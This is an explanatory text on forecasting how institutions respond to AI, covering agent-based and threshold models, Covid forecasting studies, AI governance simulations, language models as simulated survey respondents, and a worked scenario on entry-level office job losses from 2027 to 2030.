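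*Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (2025) describes a system built by In-Q-Tel, an investment firm that works with American intelligence agencies, in which models can play, advise human players, write new events and judge the results. If one model does all of these jobs, even a thousand runs may only repeat its assumptions. For example, a model that wrongly predicts voters won't care about AI will write calm voters into the story, advise the president to ignore them and then judge that the advice worked. Using different models for different jobs would help, though models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes.

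## Agent-based models and other simulations

A wargame has room for perhaps twenty players, so a facilitator usually has to invent what the public does. An agent-based model can include the public because it is a computer simulation in which thousands or even millions of simulated people follow rules and react to each other. The modeller observes the combined result, such as an epidemic or a protest. The model behind *The Limits to Growth*, by contrast, had only world totals and no individuals.

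Imperial College London used an agent-based model to advise the British government at the start of the Covid pandemic. The table lists the parts of such a model, with examples mostly from *Report 9* (Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues, 2020), which made the Imperial model famous.

| Part | What it is | In Imperial's model |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | The simulated people or organisations | The population of Great Britain, with ages and households that match the census |
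| Rules | How agents behave and affect each other | Infected people may infect those they meet. If the government asks the sick to stay at home, 70 percent of households comply. |
| Network | Who can affect whom | People in the same household, school or workplace, plus chance meetings that depend on distance |
| Environment | Whatever else the agents depend on or react to | Population density, hospital beds and government policy |
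| Time step | How far the clock moves before agents act again | A quarter of a day |
| Calibration | Adjusting unknown numbers until the results match data | The team set the number of early infections so that simulated deaths matched real deaths up to 14 March 2020. |
| Validation | Checking the results against other data | Simulated contacts resembled those in surveys of who meets whom. |

Validation is the hardest part, and it is easy to confuse with checking the program. In *CovidSim Report 9*, Ferguson, Nedjati Gilani and Laydon published the files behind the paper's main tables, which earned a certificate for reproducibility. The certificate is evidence that the program produces the published numbers, but not that real people behave like the simulated ones.

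### A protest of one or a hundred

Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) uses a small model to show how hard it can be to predict what a crowd will do from its members' opinions. His example was a riot, but the model also applies to a protest. Suppose 100 office workers are standing in a square, wondering whether to protest against the AI agents that are replacing them. Each has a threshold, the number of people who must already be protesting before that worker joins. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one worker at each number.

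The worker with threshold 0 starts shouting. The worker with threshold 1 sees one protester and joins in. The worker with threshold 2 then sees two protesters and joins, and so on until all 100 are protesting.

Raising one person's threshold from 1 to 2 increases the average threshold from 49.5 to 49.51. The first worker still starts shouting, but nobody else is willing to join a protest of one, so it ends there.

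As a formula, if r(t) is the share of the crowd protesting at step t, and F(x) is the share with a threshold of x or lower, then

r(t + 1) = F(r(t))

The protest stops growing when F(r) = r. This value of r is a fixed point, like the accurate forecast in the blackout example, and a small change in the crowd can move it a long way.

The spread of the thresholds can matter more than their average. Granovetter also tried a bell curve of thresholds with an average of 25. By his formula, the protest stops at about four people if the standard deviation (a measure of spread) is 12, but nearly everyone joins if it is 13. With the wider spread, just enough people have low thresholds to keep the protest growing until it reaches the large group near the average.

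Luck and friendship also affect the result. If crowds of 100 form at random in a city where every threshold from 0 to 99 percent is equally common, about half will produce one protester or none, because they include nobody with a threshold of 0, or one such person but nobody with a threshold of 1. When friends had more influence than strangers in Granovetter's simulations, the original crowd, in which everybody had joined, most often produced a single protester.

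Some of this fragility comes from assuming that people follow their thresholds exactly. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, let people act slightly at random, so that they sometimes join early, hold back or go home. The probability that someone with threshold T protests when L percent of the crowd is protesting becomes

p = 1 / (1 + e^(m(T − L)))

where a smaller m means more randomness. With m = 0.2, one of their settings, a worker with threshold 2 who sees one protester has a 45 percent chance of joining at each step. The missing worker with threshold 1 then hardly matters, and most of the unpredictability disappears. Randomness can also start a protest in a crowd that has no natural instigator, which Macy and Evtushenko think may help explain surprises such as the Arab Spring.

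They still agree with Granovetter that a crowd's behaviour need not match its members' average preference. This limits what forecasters can learn from opinion polls. The 86 percent of Americans who support independent safety standards for AI companies might never organise, or might protest in large numbers after one more shock. It would be more useful to ask respondents how many other people would have to protest, or change their vote, before they did the same, although many may not know.

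### A projection that people took for a forecast

People remember Report 9, published on 16 March 2020, mainly for projecting 510,000 deaths in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States. Ferguson and colleagues made both projections conditional on the "(unlikely) absence of any control measures or spontaneous changes in individual behaviour". The paper also contained much lower projections. The figures in the table, like the two well-known projections, are based on the assumption that each infected person would at first infect 2.4 others.

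| Condition | Deaths in Great Britain |
|---|---|
| No measures and no change in behaviour | 510,000 |
| Three months of isolating the sick and their households, and four of distancing for people over 70 | About 250,000 |
| Stricter measures that the government switches on and off for two years | 8,700 to 98,000 |

In the last row, the simulation includes the government's response. The government imposes social distancing, and in some runs closes schools, when the number of new Covid patients in intensive care in a week passes a set level. It relaxes these measures when the weekly number falls to a quarter of that level. With the strictest set of measures, acting at 60 patients a week led to 8,700 deaths, and acting at 400 led to 39,000. Cases were doubling about every five days at the start, so a government that waited for 400 would have acted only about two weeks later.

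Nine days after *Report 9* came out, with Britain in lockdown, Neil Ferguson told a parliamentary committee that deaths might stay below 20,000. The lower figure reflected the lockdown, and the report already included runs with fewer than 20,000 deaths. Some commentators nevertheless accused him of abandoning his forecast.

None of the figures would have been a good forecast. Over the next two years, about 160,000 to 190,000 people in the United Kingdom died of Covid, depending on the counting method. This was far below 510,000 but above every run with a switching policy. The simulated government always acted as soon as the numbers reached the set level, which the real one did not. The simulation also had no vaccines or new variants.

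Modellers who later projected the effects of reopening England faced the same confusion. *Comparison of the 2021 COVID-19 roadmap projections against public health data* describes their results as projections of plausible scenarios, not detailed forecasts. It adds that models are easy for opponents of a policy to attack, because they are one of the few publicly visible parts of the government's advice.

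### Forecasting with and without a response

Covid also provided the best available test of the static-world error, because research groups published forecasts every week that could soon be compared with actual deaths. In *Enhancing long-term forecasting*, Rahmandad, Xu and Ghaffarzadegan (2022) collected 490,210 forecasts of weekly deaths that groups had submitted to a project run with the CDC, the American public health agency. The forecasts came from 61 models and covered 57 places (the states, the territories and the whole country). They were made between April 2020 and March 2021, for one to 20 weeks ahead. The paper measures error as the gap between predicted and actual deaths, divided by the population.

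In short-range forecasts, models that extended patterns in the data did better than most models that simulated how infection spreads. Beyond four or five weeks, the order reversed. The simulations that did best at every range were the ones their makers corrected to match the latest data before each forecast.

Very few models let the epidemic change people's behaviour. Rahmandad and colleagues could confirm this feedback in only one, which switched restrictions on and off when daily deaths crossed 8 per million people. Its long-range forecasts were among the best. *A scoping review of COVID-19 modelling studies in Belgium 2020-2024* examined 105 models and found a similar gap in the statistical ones, which treated behaviour as an external input.

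The 61 models differed in too many ways to show which feature made some of them better. Rahmandad and colleagues therefore built a simple model of their own, which they could run with and without a response. In simplified form, its rule is:

transmission = normal transmission × weather effect / (1 + α × perceived risk)^γ

Perceived risk follows recent deaths with a delay. The numbers α and γ set how strongly people and governments react. The researchers estimated them separately for each state from the data available before each forecast. With γ = 1, the formula is the same as the one for bank fraud, with infections in place of fraud.

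Each version of the model made forecasts for 53 places on 46 dates, which gave 46,116 comparisons with actual deaths. With the response included, the model beat the median forecast of the whole group, which is a hard standard because extreme forecasts don't affect a median. It did significantly worse than the median without the response, and worse than most of the individual models. Removing the weather effect or the correction to the latest data reduced accuracy less.

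A forecasting method that looks static did surprisingly well, beating many of the 61 models by predicting that weekly deaths would stay at their latest level. Rahmandad and colleagues explain that people become careful when deaths rise, which reduces infections, and relax when deaths fall, which increases them. The epidemic therefore keeps returning to a state in which each infected person infects about one other, and deaths stay roughly level, so a prediction of constant deaths allows for people adjusting their behaviour. The static-world error is to assume that people behave the same way as deaths grow.

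This is strong evidence, but slightly weaker than the number of forecasts suggests. The states went through the same waves at similar times, so a model that got the autumn of 2020 right by luck would have looked accurate in dozens of states at once. Rahmandad and colleagues designed their model after the event and admit that hindsight probably helped them. They tested only forecasts of deaths, and only for the period before vaccines and the Delta variant had much effect. Another of the best long-range models seems to have had no built-in response, so a forecaster can sometimes do equally well with a good guess about how transmission will change.

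According to *Accurate long-range forecasting of COVID-19 mortality in the USA*, holding influences such as people's daily contacts fixed is approximately valid for about one week but not for four or more. Gozzi, Perra and Vespignani (2025), in *Comparative evaluation of behavioral epidemic models using COVID-19 data*, compared three models that all include changes in behaviour, so they did not test what happens when a model leaves behaviour out. Queen Mary University of London's *Epidemic modelling and the challenge of accounting for human behaviour* reports that the models that calculated people's reactions from the epidemic itself often matched or beat the data-driven approach in nine regions, including in forecasts. Such models are useful for forecasting because nobody has data on future behaviour.

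### Different rules, same data

*The paradox of neglecting changes in behavior* (Pant, Lalovic and colleagues, 2026) fitted models to deaths from the first wave of Covid in 19 American states and Washington, D.C. Some of the models let people's behavior change during the wave, and one did not. In all 20 places, the model without behavior change gave a lower estimate of how infectious the virus was than the others did, typically by 1.26 people infected per early case. It also gave a higher estimate of the share of people who would eventually catch the virus, typically by 3 percentage points. Both errors arose because the model used a single transmission rate for the whole wave, which was too low for the start, when people were still behaving normally, and too high for the end.

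Forecasters of AI could make the same pair of errors. If they measure how fast AI agents spread during years when regulation and public distrust are already slowing adoption, they will underestimate how fast the agents would spread without those limits. If they then assume that the limits never tighten, they may still overestimate how far the agents will spread.

Pant and colleagues tried three formulas for how people react to deaths. Each fitted better than the model without a response in at least 18 of the 20 places, and in many places all three fitted about equally well. The data showed that people had reacted but gave much less evidence about the exact rule they followed.

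Two rules for how people respond to an epidemic can fit past data about equally well and still produce different forecasts. Suppose each infected person would infect 3.5 others if nobody reacted, and that a state has so far had at most 50 deaths a day, at which point people's reactions halved the number of infections per person. Under one rule, every further 50 daily deaths halve that number again. Under the other, the number is 3.5 / (1 + daily deaths/50). At 25 deaths a day, the rules give 2.5 and 2.3, a difference that would be hard to detect in noisy data. At 100 deaths a day, they give 0.9 and 1.2, so the epidemic shrinks under the first rule and keeps growing under the second.

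Agent-based models are more exposed to this problem because they have more rules. Ten yes-or-no choices about how agents behave already produce 1,024 versions of a model, and many of them may reproduce the same curve. Those versions can still respond differently to a change, as Granovetter's crowds show. The crowd in which one worker's threshold changed from 1 to 2 produces exactly one protester. So does a crowd in which one worker has a threshold of 0 and the other 99 would never protest. If a newcomer with a threshold of 1 joins, everyone in the first crowd protests, while the second crowd produces only two protesters.

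Modellers can rule out some versions by matching several kinds of data at once, such as how many joined, who they were and in what order they joined, but few have had the chance to do this. *Heterogeneous estimations of non-pharmaceutical mitigation behavior during the COVID-19 pandemic* notes that most epidemic models that include behaviour are theoretical and have had little testing against real data.

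### How far the Covid result carries over to AI

The Covid studies support the rule that forecasts that leave out people's responses get worse once they look further ahead than the time people take to react. People took a few weeks to react to Covid. Since 2024, the faster responses to AI from governments and courts have taken between two and fifteen months. By analogy, a forecast can usually hold the law fixed for next month but not for 2030.

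The size of the improvement does not carry over to AI forecasting. Rahmandad and colleagues found that comparisons based on a few dozen data points could mislead, and concluded that a reliable one needs thousands. AI forecasters have only a few elections and major laws to learn from, and each new capability arrives only once. A Covid modeller could estimate how people in Ohio would react in November from how they had reacted in April. No country has yet been through a fast AI takeoff, so forecasters can't estimate reactions to one in the same way.

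*Data-informed parameter estimation in behavioral epidemic models* found in simulation experiments that estimates of how people respond to an epidemic are biased in its early stages. AI policy is probably still at an early stage, so estimates of how institutions will respond to AI may also be biased. New laws may change those responses, as Lucas warned about economic policy.

The direction of the response is also less certain for AI than it was for Covid. When Covid deaths rose, people mostly became more careful, so modellers could assume that the response would slow the spread and only had to estimate by how much. When AI improves, voters may demand limits while investors pay for faster progress. Because these responses push in opposite directions, a model that includes only one of them could be less accurate than a model that includes neither.

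### Simulations of AI and institutions

With so little data, most simulations of AI governance explore assumptions instead of forecasting. In *To Regulate or Not* (2020), for example, The Anh Han and colleagues simulated a race between AI developers. Each developer either takes safety precautions, which require money and time, or skips them and moves faster at the risk of a disaster. Developers tend to copy whoever is doing best. When the race is short, developers who skip precautions win, and society is worse off. But the developers' interests conflict with society's only for some combinations of risk and race length, so a rule applied in all conditions can do harm. The model can't show which combination the real world is in.

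Results like this, and the policy advice drawn from them, can depend heavily on how the agents make decisions. In *Trust AI Regulation?* (2024), Zainab Alalawi and colleagues simulated users, developers and regulators, and found that regulation worked better when users made their trust in AI conditional on regulators doing their job. In *Do LLMs Trust AI Regulation?* (2025), Alessio Buscemi and colleagues had language models play the same three roles. The language models were more suspicious and less cooperative than the original agents, and conditional trust could make outcomes worse. Results also varied between language models.

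Thresholds like Granovetter's could also describe how firms adopt AI. An insurer might buy AI agents only once 30 percent of its rivals have them. To forecast adoption this way, a modeller would need to know how thresholds vary between firms, and a survey of how many firms already use AI doesn't provide that.

*A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence* (Chakraborty, 2026) uses equations to simulate how four averages affect one another: people's wellbeing, AI's development, governance and conflict. It does not model individual agents. Its "coexistence index" is 0.991 with moderate governance, 0.320 with none and 0.352 with too much.

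Much of the result follows from how the index is defined. It is high only if wellbeing, AI development and governance are all high and conflict is under control, so removing governance lowers it even if no one is worse off. Too much governance holds back AI development, which lowers the index even if people are content. Another measure, of "domination" by AI, compares AI development with wellbeing and governance, so it also gets worse without governance.

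More of the result comes from the equations, which assume that governance restrains conflict and that weakly governed contact between people and AI creates it. Without governance, conflict in the simulation rises from 0.060 to 0.374 and people fare worse, but a modeller who assumed that governance provokes conflict would probably have found something different. The fuller mathematical version assumes that society always moves in whatever direction most increases a coexistence score. Chakraborty proves that this score never falls, which follows directly from that assumption.

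Chakraborty also ran the simulation from 1,225 starting points with different levels of AI development and governance. About 52.5 percent ended in coexistence, 40.5 percent in domination by AI and 7 percent in a state where nobody benefits much. The starting level of AI development affected the outcome more than the starting level of governance. The percentages depend on which starting points Chakraborty chose, so they are not probabilities. One of the paper's theorems guarantees that society reaches the same end state from every starting point if a certain stability condition holds. The simulation reached three kinds of end state, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

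Chakraborty fairly describes the simulations as tests of the theory's internal consistency, not measurements of real societies. A simple further test would be to leave governance out of the index, report people's wellbeing alone, and see how much of the gap between 0.991 and 0.320 remains.

*From Firms to Computation* (Harré, 2025) adapts the Price equation, which biologists use to describe evolution. The equation splits the change in an average into two parts, one from some groups growing faster than others and one from changes inside the groups. Suppose two AI companies start at the same size. The careful one scores 8 for safety and grows by 10 percent, and the careless one scores 4 and grows by 50 percent. The industry's average safety score, weighted by size, falls from 6 to (1.1 × 8 + 1.5 × 4) / 2.6 = 5.7, although neither company has changed its practices.

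The Price equation is useful for seeing how competition can change an industry's norms without anyone deciding to change them. But it is an accounting identity, so it holds whatever happens. To use it for forecasting, a forecaster has to supply the growth rates, which depend on customers, investors and regulators.

Paz (2025), in *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance*, argues that AI companies will adapt to a law, for example by splitting a system into parts that each fall below the legal threshold, and that governments should simulate such reactions before they regulate. The method comes from research on why engineering students drop out. Paz considers universities and the AI industry similar enough for the lessons to transfer, since students also adapt to rules in ways nobody intended. But a regulator dealing with a handful of leading AI companies has far fewer chances to correct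 its model than a university, which can watch a new group of students go through the same courses every year.

### Language models as simulated citizens

In an ordinary agent-based model, the modeler must specify in advance how a citizen reacts to each kind of event. A language model can instead read about an event and answer as, for example, a 58-year-old nurse from Ohio. Surveys can show whether such answers resemble those of real people, at least for opinions people already hold.

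The most encouraging evidence comes from *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), by Joon Sung Park and colleagues. They interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each, gave a language model the transcripts, and had it answer a standard social survey as each person. The model matched people's real answers about 69 percent of the time. People who retook the survey two weeks later matched their own earlier answers 81 percent of the time, so the model was about 85 percent as accurate as people were at reproducing their own answers. With only a person's age, sex, race and political views, it was about 71 percent as accurate.

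Language models can also predict how people react to something new, which matters more for forecasting a response. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (2024), Luke Hewitt and colleagues had GPT-4 predict the results of 70 American survey experiments, in which some participants read, for instance, a persuasive message. Its predictions correlated strongly with the real effects (0.85, where 1 would be perfect), including for studies unpublished when the model was trained. But these experiments measured what people answered minutes after reading a text, whereas institutions respond over months, while people argue with each other and parties take sides.

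Simulated citizens also tend to be too alike. In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?* (2024), James Bisbee and colleagues asked ChatGPT to play American survey respondents and rate how warmly they felt towards various groups. The averages were close to those of a real survey, but the answers varied much less. Small changes in wording altered the results, as did repeating the same questions a few months later. Models newer than the 2023 ones tested may do better, but a forecaster would have to check the spread of the answers as well as the average.

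Large simulations can narrow the spread of thresholds further. In *On the Limits of Agency in Agent-Based Models*, Ayush Chopra and colleagues (2024) simulated 8.4 million New Yorkers by grouping similar people and asking a language model about each group, since running the model separately for each person would take a great deal of computing. Grouping can easily hide the rare person who would protest alone. If real thresholds had an average of 25 and a standard deviation of 13, nearly all of Granovetter's 100 people would end up protesting, but a simulation with the same average and a standard deviation of 10 would show almost all of them staying at home.

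## Building an AI scenario in which institutions respond

Matrices, games and simulations each leave something out, but a forecaster can use each for the part of a scenario that suits it. One way to combine them has eight steps:

1. Write the static forecast.
2. List the present state of each institution, with a date.
3. Give each institution a response rule, with a trigger, a lag, a direction, a strength and the evidence for it.
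4. Check that the rules fit together.
5. Let people play the decisions that the evidence leaves open.
6. Simulate only what data can calibrate.
7. Publish several branches with probabilities and early indicators.
8. Score the branches and the rules later.

Nobody has tested whether all eight together produce better forecasts. An example scenario is the loss of entry-level office jobs in the United States from 2027 to 2030, with firms, workers, voters, legislators and AI developers as the actors.

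### The static forecast and the present state

In May 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI could eliminate about half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, 2025). The decline so far has been much slower. Fortune (2026) reported that in April 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was shrinking by 3.8 percent a year.

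A forecaster could start with 100 such jobs at the end of 2026 and expect 4 to disappear in 2027. If better AI agents increase the annual loss by 4 each year, 8 jobs disappear in 2028, 12 in 2029 and 16 in 2030. The static forecast is a loss of 40 jobs over the four years. Only the first year's figure comes from data, and the later figures are illustrative, as are all the strengths, thresholds and probabilities in the rest of the example.

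The forecaster then writes down where each institution stands. For firms, the best evidence is the latest version of the same study. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) use payroll records of several million American workers up to June 2026 and find no widespread job loss across the economy. But since November 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds has fallen by about 11 percent in the more exposed occupations and grown by about 10 percent in the others. Employment in the exposed group is therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest. Firms have mostly hired fewer young people instead of dismissing them, and have not cut base pay.

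Voters are worried about AI but have other priorities. In an October 2026 poll reported in *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* (Blake, 2026), nearly 80 percent called protecting workers in the age of AI very or extremely important. A month earlier, only 1 percent had named technology as the country's most important problem.

State legislators have mostly asked employers for information. A California law signed in September 2026 will require employers to give notice when AI causes mass layoffs, but only from July 2027 (Giella 2026, *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*). New York has asked about AI in layoff notices since 2025, and Connecticut since October 2026. Congress is considering several bills, many of them about training. A bill from Senator Ron Wyden would extend unemployment benefits to 52 weeks when unemployment reaches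 8.5 percent. Meanwhile, AI developers are attracting money and competitors as their revenue grows.

These facts leave the total at 40 but change how to interpret it. Most of the 40 are jobs that firms never fill, so layoff notices would not include them. New York received no notices citing AI in the first year, either because AI was not causing the layoffs or because employers did not admit it. Employers' announcements suggest that some did not admit it, since they blamed AI for 142,393 American job cuts in the first eleven months of 2026.

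### Response rules

| Actor | Trigger | Lag | Effect on the 100 jobs | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI developers | Firms buy more agents | 1 year | Lower prices add 3 to each year's loss from 2028 | Fair for the direction, since high revenue has drawn in investors and rivals |
| Firms | Too few trained juniors to promote | Several years | New hiring cuts each year's loss by 5 from 2029 | Weak, though demand for experienced staff has held up |
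| Workers | Months of failed applications | 1–2 years | None, but half of those affected find other work | Fair, since young people's employment in less exposed jobs has grown |
| Voters | A year-end count shows 15 jobs gone | 3 months | None directly, but they press legislators | Weak, since polls differ on how much voters care |
| Legislators | Pressure from voters | 9 months | A subsidy for junior posts halves later losses | Weak, since most current bills would help people who lose jobs, not save the jobs |

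The developers' response alone raises the yearly losses to 4, 11, 15 and 19, a total of 49. When firms start training juniors again, the last two figures fall to 10 and 14, and the total falls to 39. By the end of 2028, 15 jobs have been lost, so voters react and the subsidy takes effect in January 2030. It halves that year's loss from 14 to 7, which reduces the total to 32.

The lag assumed for legislators is optimistic. California's law will take about ten months just to go from signature to effect. If Congress needed a year longer than the table allows, the subsidy would arrive after 2030 and the total would remain 39.

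Workers' responses change how much harm job losses cause, but not how many jobs are lost. If half of the people who would have held the 32 lost jobs find other work, 16 are left without work. Those moves would also widen the 19 percent gap, because more young people would be working in the less exposed occupations used for comparison. A forecaster who watched only that gap could conclude that the harm was growing when workers were successfully moving to other jobs.

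### Checks, players and simulation

With five actors, a forecaster can check the scenario's consistency by hand, but a larger set would need cross-impact balances. Suppose longer benefits were triggered by 8.5 percent unemployment, as in Wyden's bill, and the exposed occupations provided five million jobs for people aged 22 to 25. Losing 40 percent of those jobs would put at most two million people out of work, or about 1.2 percent of a labour force of 170 million. A scenario in which this loss alone triggered the longer benefits would probably be inconsistent, so the table uses voters' alarm as the trigger instead of the unemployment rate.

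Another conflict is harder to remove. Firms will return to training juniors only if they still need experienced staff, but in the static forecast, agents keep getting much better. If agents can do the experienced workers' jobs by 2029, firms have no reason to train replacements. The scenario therefore splits into two, one in which firms still need experienced staff and one in which they don't. In the second, the total is 49 without the subsidy and about 40 with it.

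Human players can decide whether Congress would pass the subsidy. Several groups could play legislators, employers, unions and AI companies, starting from the situation at the end of 2028. They might choose something that isn't in the table. For example, *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that Gene Sperling, who advised three presidents on economic policy, wants the government to use revenue from AI to create jobs in caregiving, education and public services. That would leave the loss of office jobs at 39 but give many of the people affected other work.

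Firms' hiring is a better subject for simulation, because payroll records cover many occupations every month. A modeller could fit a model to data up to 2025 and test it on 2026. The model would still need to separate AI's effect from other causes. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive, not causal. The gap shrinks when they account for education, part of it began before generative AI, and it is larger in their sample than in national surveys.

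Suppose AI causes only half of the present decline, and every AI effect is half as strong. AI then eliminates 19.5 jobs instead of 39, and other causes eliminate 2 a year, or 8 in all, for a smaller total loss of about 28. But because only 11.5 jobs have gone by the end of 2028, voters react a year later, and Congress doesn't provide the subsidy until after 2030, too late to reduce the loss within the forecast period.

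### Publishing and scoring

The forecaster now has several branches to publish.

| Branch | Jobs lost by the end of 2030 | Probability | Early indicator |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes half of the present decline | 28 | 30% | Fewer than 9 jobs lost in 2028 |
| AI causes nearly all of it, firms train juniors again, and a subsidy starts in 2030 | 32 | 15% | A subsidy bill passes a congressional committee by mid-2029 |
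| The same, but without a subsidy | 39 | 25% | No such bill by mid-2029 |
| Agents replace experienced staff too | 40–49 | 20% | Employment of experienced workers falls in exposed occupations |
| Anything else | Unknown | 10% | – |

The static figure of 40 is now towards the high end, though worse outcomes remain possible. Readers could follow two of the indicators on the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard*, which tracks employment by age and exposure to AI. The last row is included because the forecaster has certainly missed something.

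The forecaster has to commit to a measure now to score the branches in 2031. Brynjolfsson and colleagues first reported a 13 percent decline for July 2025, but they now report 15 percent for the same month because they switched to a simpler measure. The forecaster also has to score each rule separately. The developers' and firms' responses nearly cancel out, changing the total only from 40 to 39, so a correct total would be little evidence that either rule was right.

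### How three published sets treat society

The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes five futures, from "Slow Burn", in which AI progress slows, to "Take-Off", in which AI outperforms experts at nearly all mental work. It scores each future from 1 to 5 on six uncertainties: capability, access to models, security, adoption, labour displacement and global cooperation. The method dates from 2023, when the office combined the two extremes of five uncertainties in all 32 possible ways. It removed the implausible combinations, and experts voted on the remaining 13 to choose five.

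Social factors are separate axes in this set. The 2026 update separated labour displacement from adoption, so a scenario can combine wide use of AI with few job losses. Public trust is still part of adoption. The axes are not fully independent, because more capable AI generally leads to more adoption in these scenarios. The office lists this assumption as a limitation.

The office deliberately left out any policy response by the UK government, and gave no probabilities. This makes sense for officials who want to test their own policies against each future, but it also makes the set a conditional projection for Britain. The same exclusion in the jobs example would leave out the legislators' response and keep everyone else's. The office concedes that trust could be one of the most important influences on adoption, especially if it led to government intervention, which the scenarios exclude.

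In *Advanced AI*, Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) wrote another five scenarios for the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank. They began with 25 factors and kept nine that were as causally independent of each other as possible, such as whether AI can automate its own research. Nine yes-or-no factors give 512 combinations. They discarded those that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and grouped the rest.

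The Centre for Future Generations includes social factors among its nine independent factors, such as rivalry between the United States and China and an international safety agreement. It left out public backlash and job losses because it classifies the first as a cause that makes an agreement more likely and the second as a consequence of how autonomous AI becomes.

This selection keeps the scenarios distinct, but it leaves out the loop in which job losses cause a backlash, which leads to rules that affect AI. The writers could put the loop back when they told each story year by year, and they did restore some responses this way. In one pair of endings, for instance, computing power for training grows much more slowly after a major AI incident. But the combinations they chose from could not show when such a response would occur.

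*Preparing for the Age of AI*, from Germany's appliedAI Institute, defines its three projections solely by how fast AI capabilities advance over 36 months. It assigns a probability of 5 percent to a plateau, 50 percent to continued progress at the recent pace, and 45 percent to acceleration. It treats social responses as consequences that shape the outcome within each projection, and slow procurement, limited skills and competitive pressure as background conditions in all three.

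The institute chose a short horizon because feedback between capabilities, investment and institutions becomes too hard to untangle after three years. That reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, since governments and courts can respond to AI well within three years. The probabilities also contain an unstated social forecast, because a plateau would become more likely if investors stopped paying for data centres or governments restricted training. The institute does plan to revise its estimates when specified triggers occur, which neither of the other sets offers in the same form.

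### Scenario scrutiny

A scenario can also test a policy. In *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, the AI Futures Project, which wrote AI 2027, challenges anyone with a proposal to write a plausible story in which the policy improves the world. The writer keeps asking what happens next and whether "the world is in equilibrium", meaning that every actor is already doing whatever best serves its interests, given what the others are doing.

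The test can expose a slogan without a plan, a bad analogy or an actor who ignores its own incentives. Retraining programmes, for example, helped in earlier waves of automation because displaced workers could move to new jobs. A scenario in which AI can do all office work has to specify which jobs are left, and how long they will last once AI improves robots. The project's own plan had a similar gap, because it called for the United States and China to agree on a pause when much of the technology for checking compliance did not exist. When the writers realised this, they added an earlier crash programme to develop it.

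Applying the test to the jobs example reveals a weakness in the subsidy. A firm could rename existing posts "junior", collect the money and still give the new work to agents. Legislators would have to limit the subsidy to additional young employees, which requires a record of how many each firm had before. The assumption that the subsidy halves losses is doubtful until someone has written these details into the scenario.

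One commenter questioned the equilibrium test, citing President Trump's tariffs as evidence that leaders do not reliably follow national interests. An AI Futures Project writer replied that a plan may depend on irrational behaviour if its author argues that the behaviour is likely. Another commenter wanted scenarios to state who has the authority to pause or enforce anything, since an author can assume that authority without saying so.

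Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the project's own scenario, AI 2040, cannot stress-test a policy if it assumes the political change that the policy needs. He is right about whether the policy will be adopted, but the scenario can still test what would happen afterwards. Its writers were self-critical on that question, estimating a roughly 48 percent chance that the agreement would fail or be badly weakened within ten years. The project also treats a plausible success story as a minimum requirement for a policy, not as proof that the policy is good.

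### Does more detail make a scenario worse?

Adding a detail to a story can't make it more likely, and usually makes it less likely. If a scenario has ten steps and each has a 90 percent chance of following from the last, the whole sequence has only about a 35 percent chance of happening. Yet details make a story easier to imagine and so more convincing. The conjunction fallacy is the belief that a combination of events is more likely than one of those events alone.

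Experts also make the mistake of judging a detailed scenario more likely than one of its parts. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to suspend diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and relations would then be suspended. The second group's typical estimate was about three times as high, although its scenario also required an invasion.

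Scenario writers have done little research on this danger. *The Scenario Planning Paradox* (Spaniol and Rowland, 2018) describes Paul Schoemaker's experiments on overconfidence and the conjunction fallacy in business students, published in 1993, as a rare exception in a field that needs more testing. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that writing a scenario can make its authors overestimate its likelihood, and notes that it would be awkward to write "Then, with 38% probability, the United States nationalizes AGI" in the middle of a story.

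Each added detail makes a scenario less likely, which is a decisive objection to treating one detailed story as a forecast. It is a much weaker objection to including institutional responses, because a forecast that leaves institutions out still assumes that they stay the same. If each of five institutions independently has an 80 percent chance of staying the same until 2030, the chance that all five do is only 33 percent.

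Branches deal with most of the problem, provided the forecaster also adds up the probabilities of those that lead to the same outcome. In the jobs example, no branch has a probability above 30 percent, but two branches lead to a loss of at least 35 jobs, so the chance of that loss is at least 45 percent. A reader who needs only that figure should get it before the stories. The forecaster should also estimate the figure separately before writing the stories, and explain any large difference between the two estimates.

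### When a conditional projection is better

Sometimes the first of the eight steps is enough, if the forecaster states the conditions. A state employment office that wants to know how many junior office jobs will disappear in 2027 can use the figure of 4 in 100, assuming that firms keep cutting back at the recent rate and no new law changes that rate. California's notice rule starts halfway through the year and only requires information, so it is unlikely to affect the figure much by December.

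A conditional projection also suits a minister deciding whether to subsidise junior posts, because a forecast that already includes a 15 percent chance of the subsidy would obscure what happens without it.

The hardest case is a long forecast with very weak evidence about responses. In the jobs example, the guess about firms' training changes the total by 10, and the guess about the subsidy changes it by 7. If the forecaster can't defend either number, it is more honest to publish the 40 with its conditions and list the responses that could raise or lower it. A student choosing a degree in 2026 would still need more than that, because they will look for work in 2030 under the laws and hiring practices that exist then.
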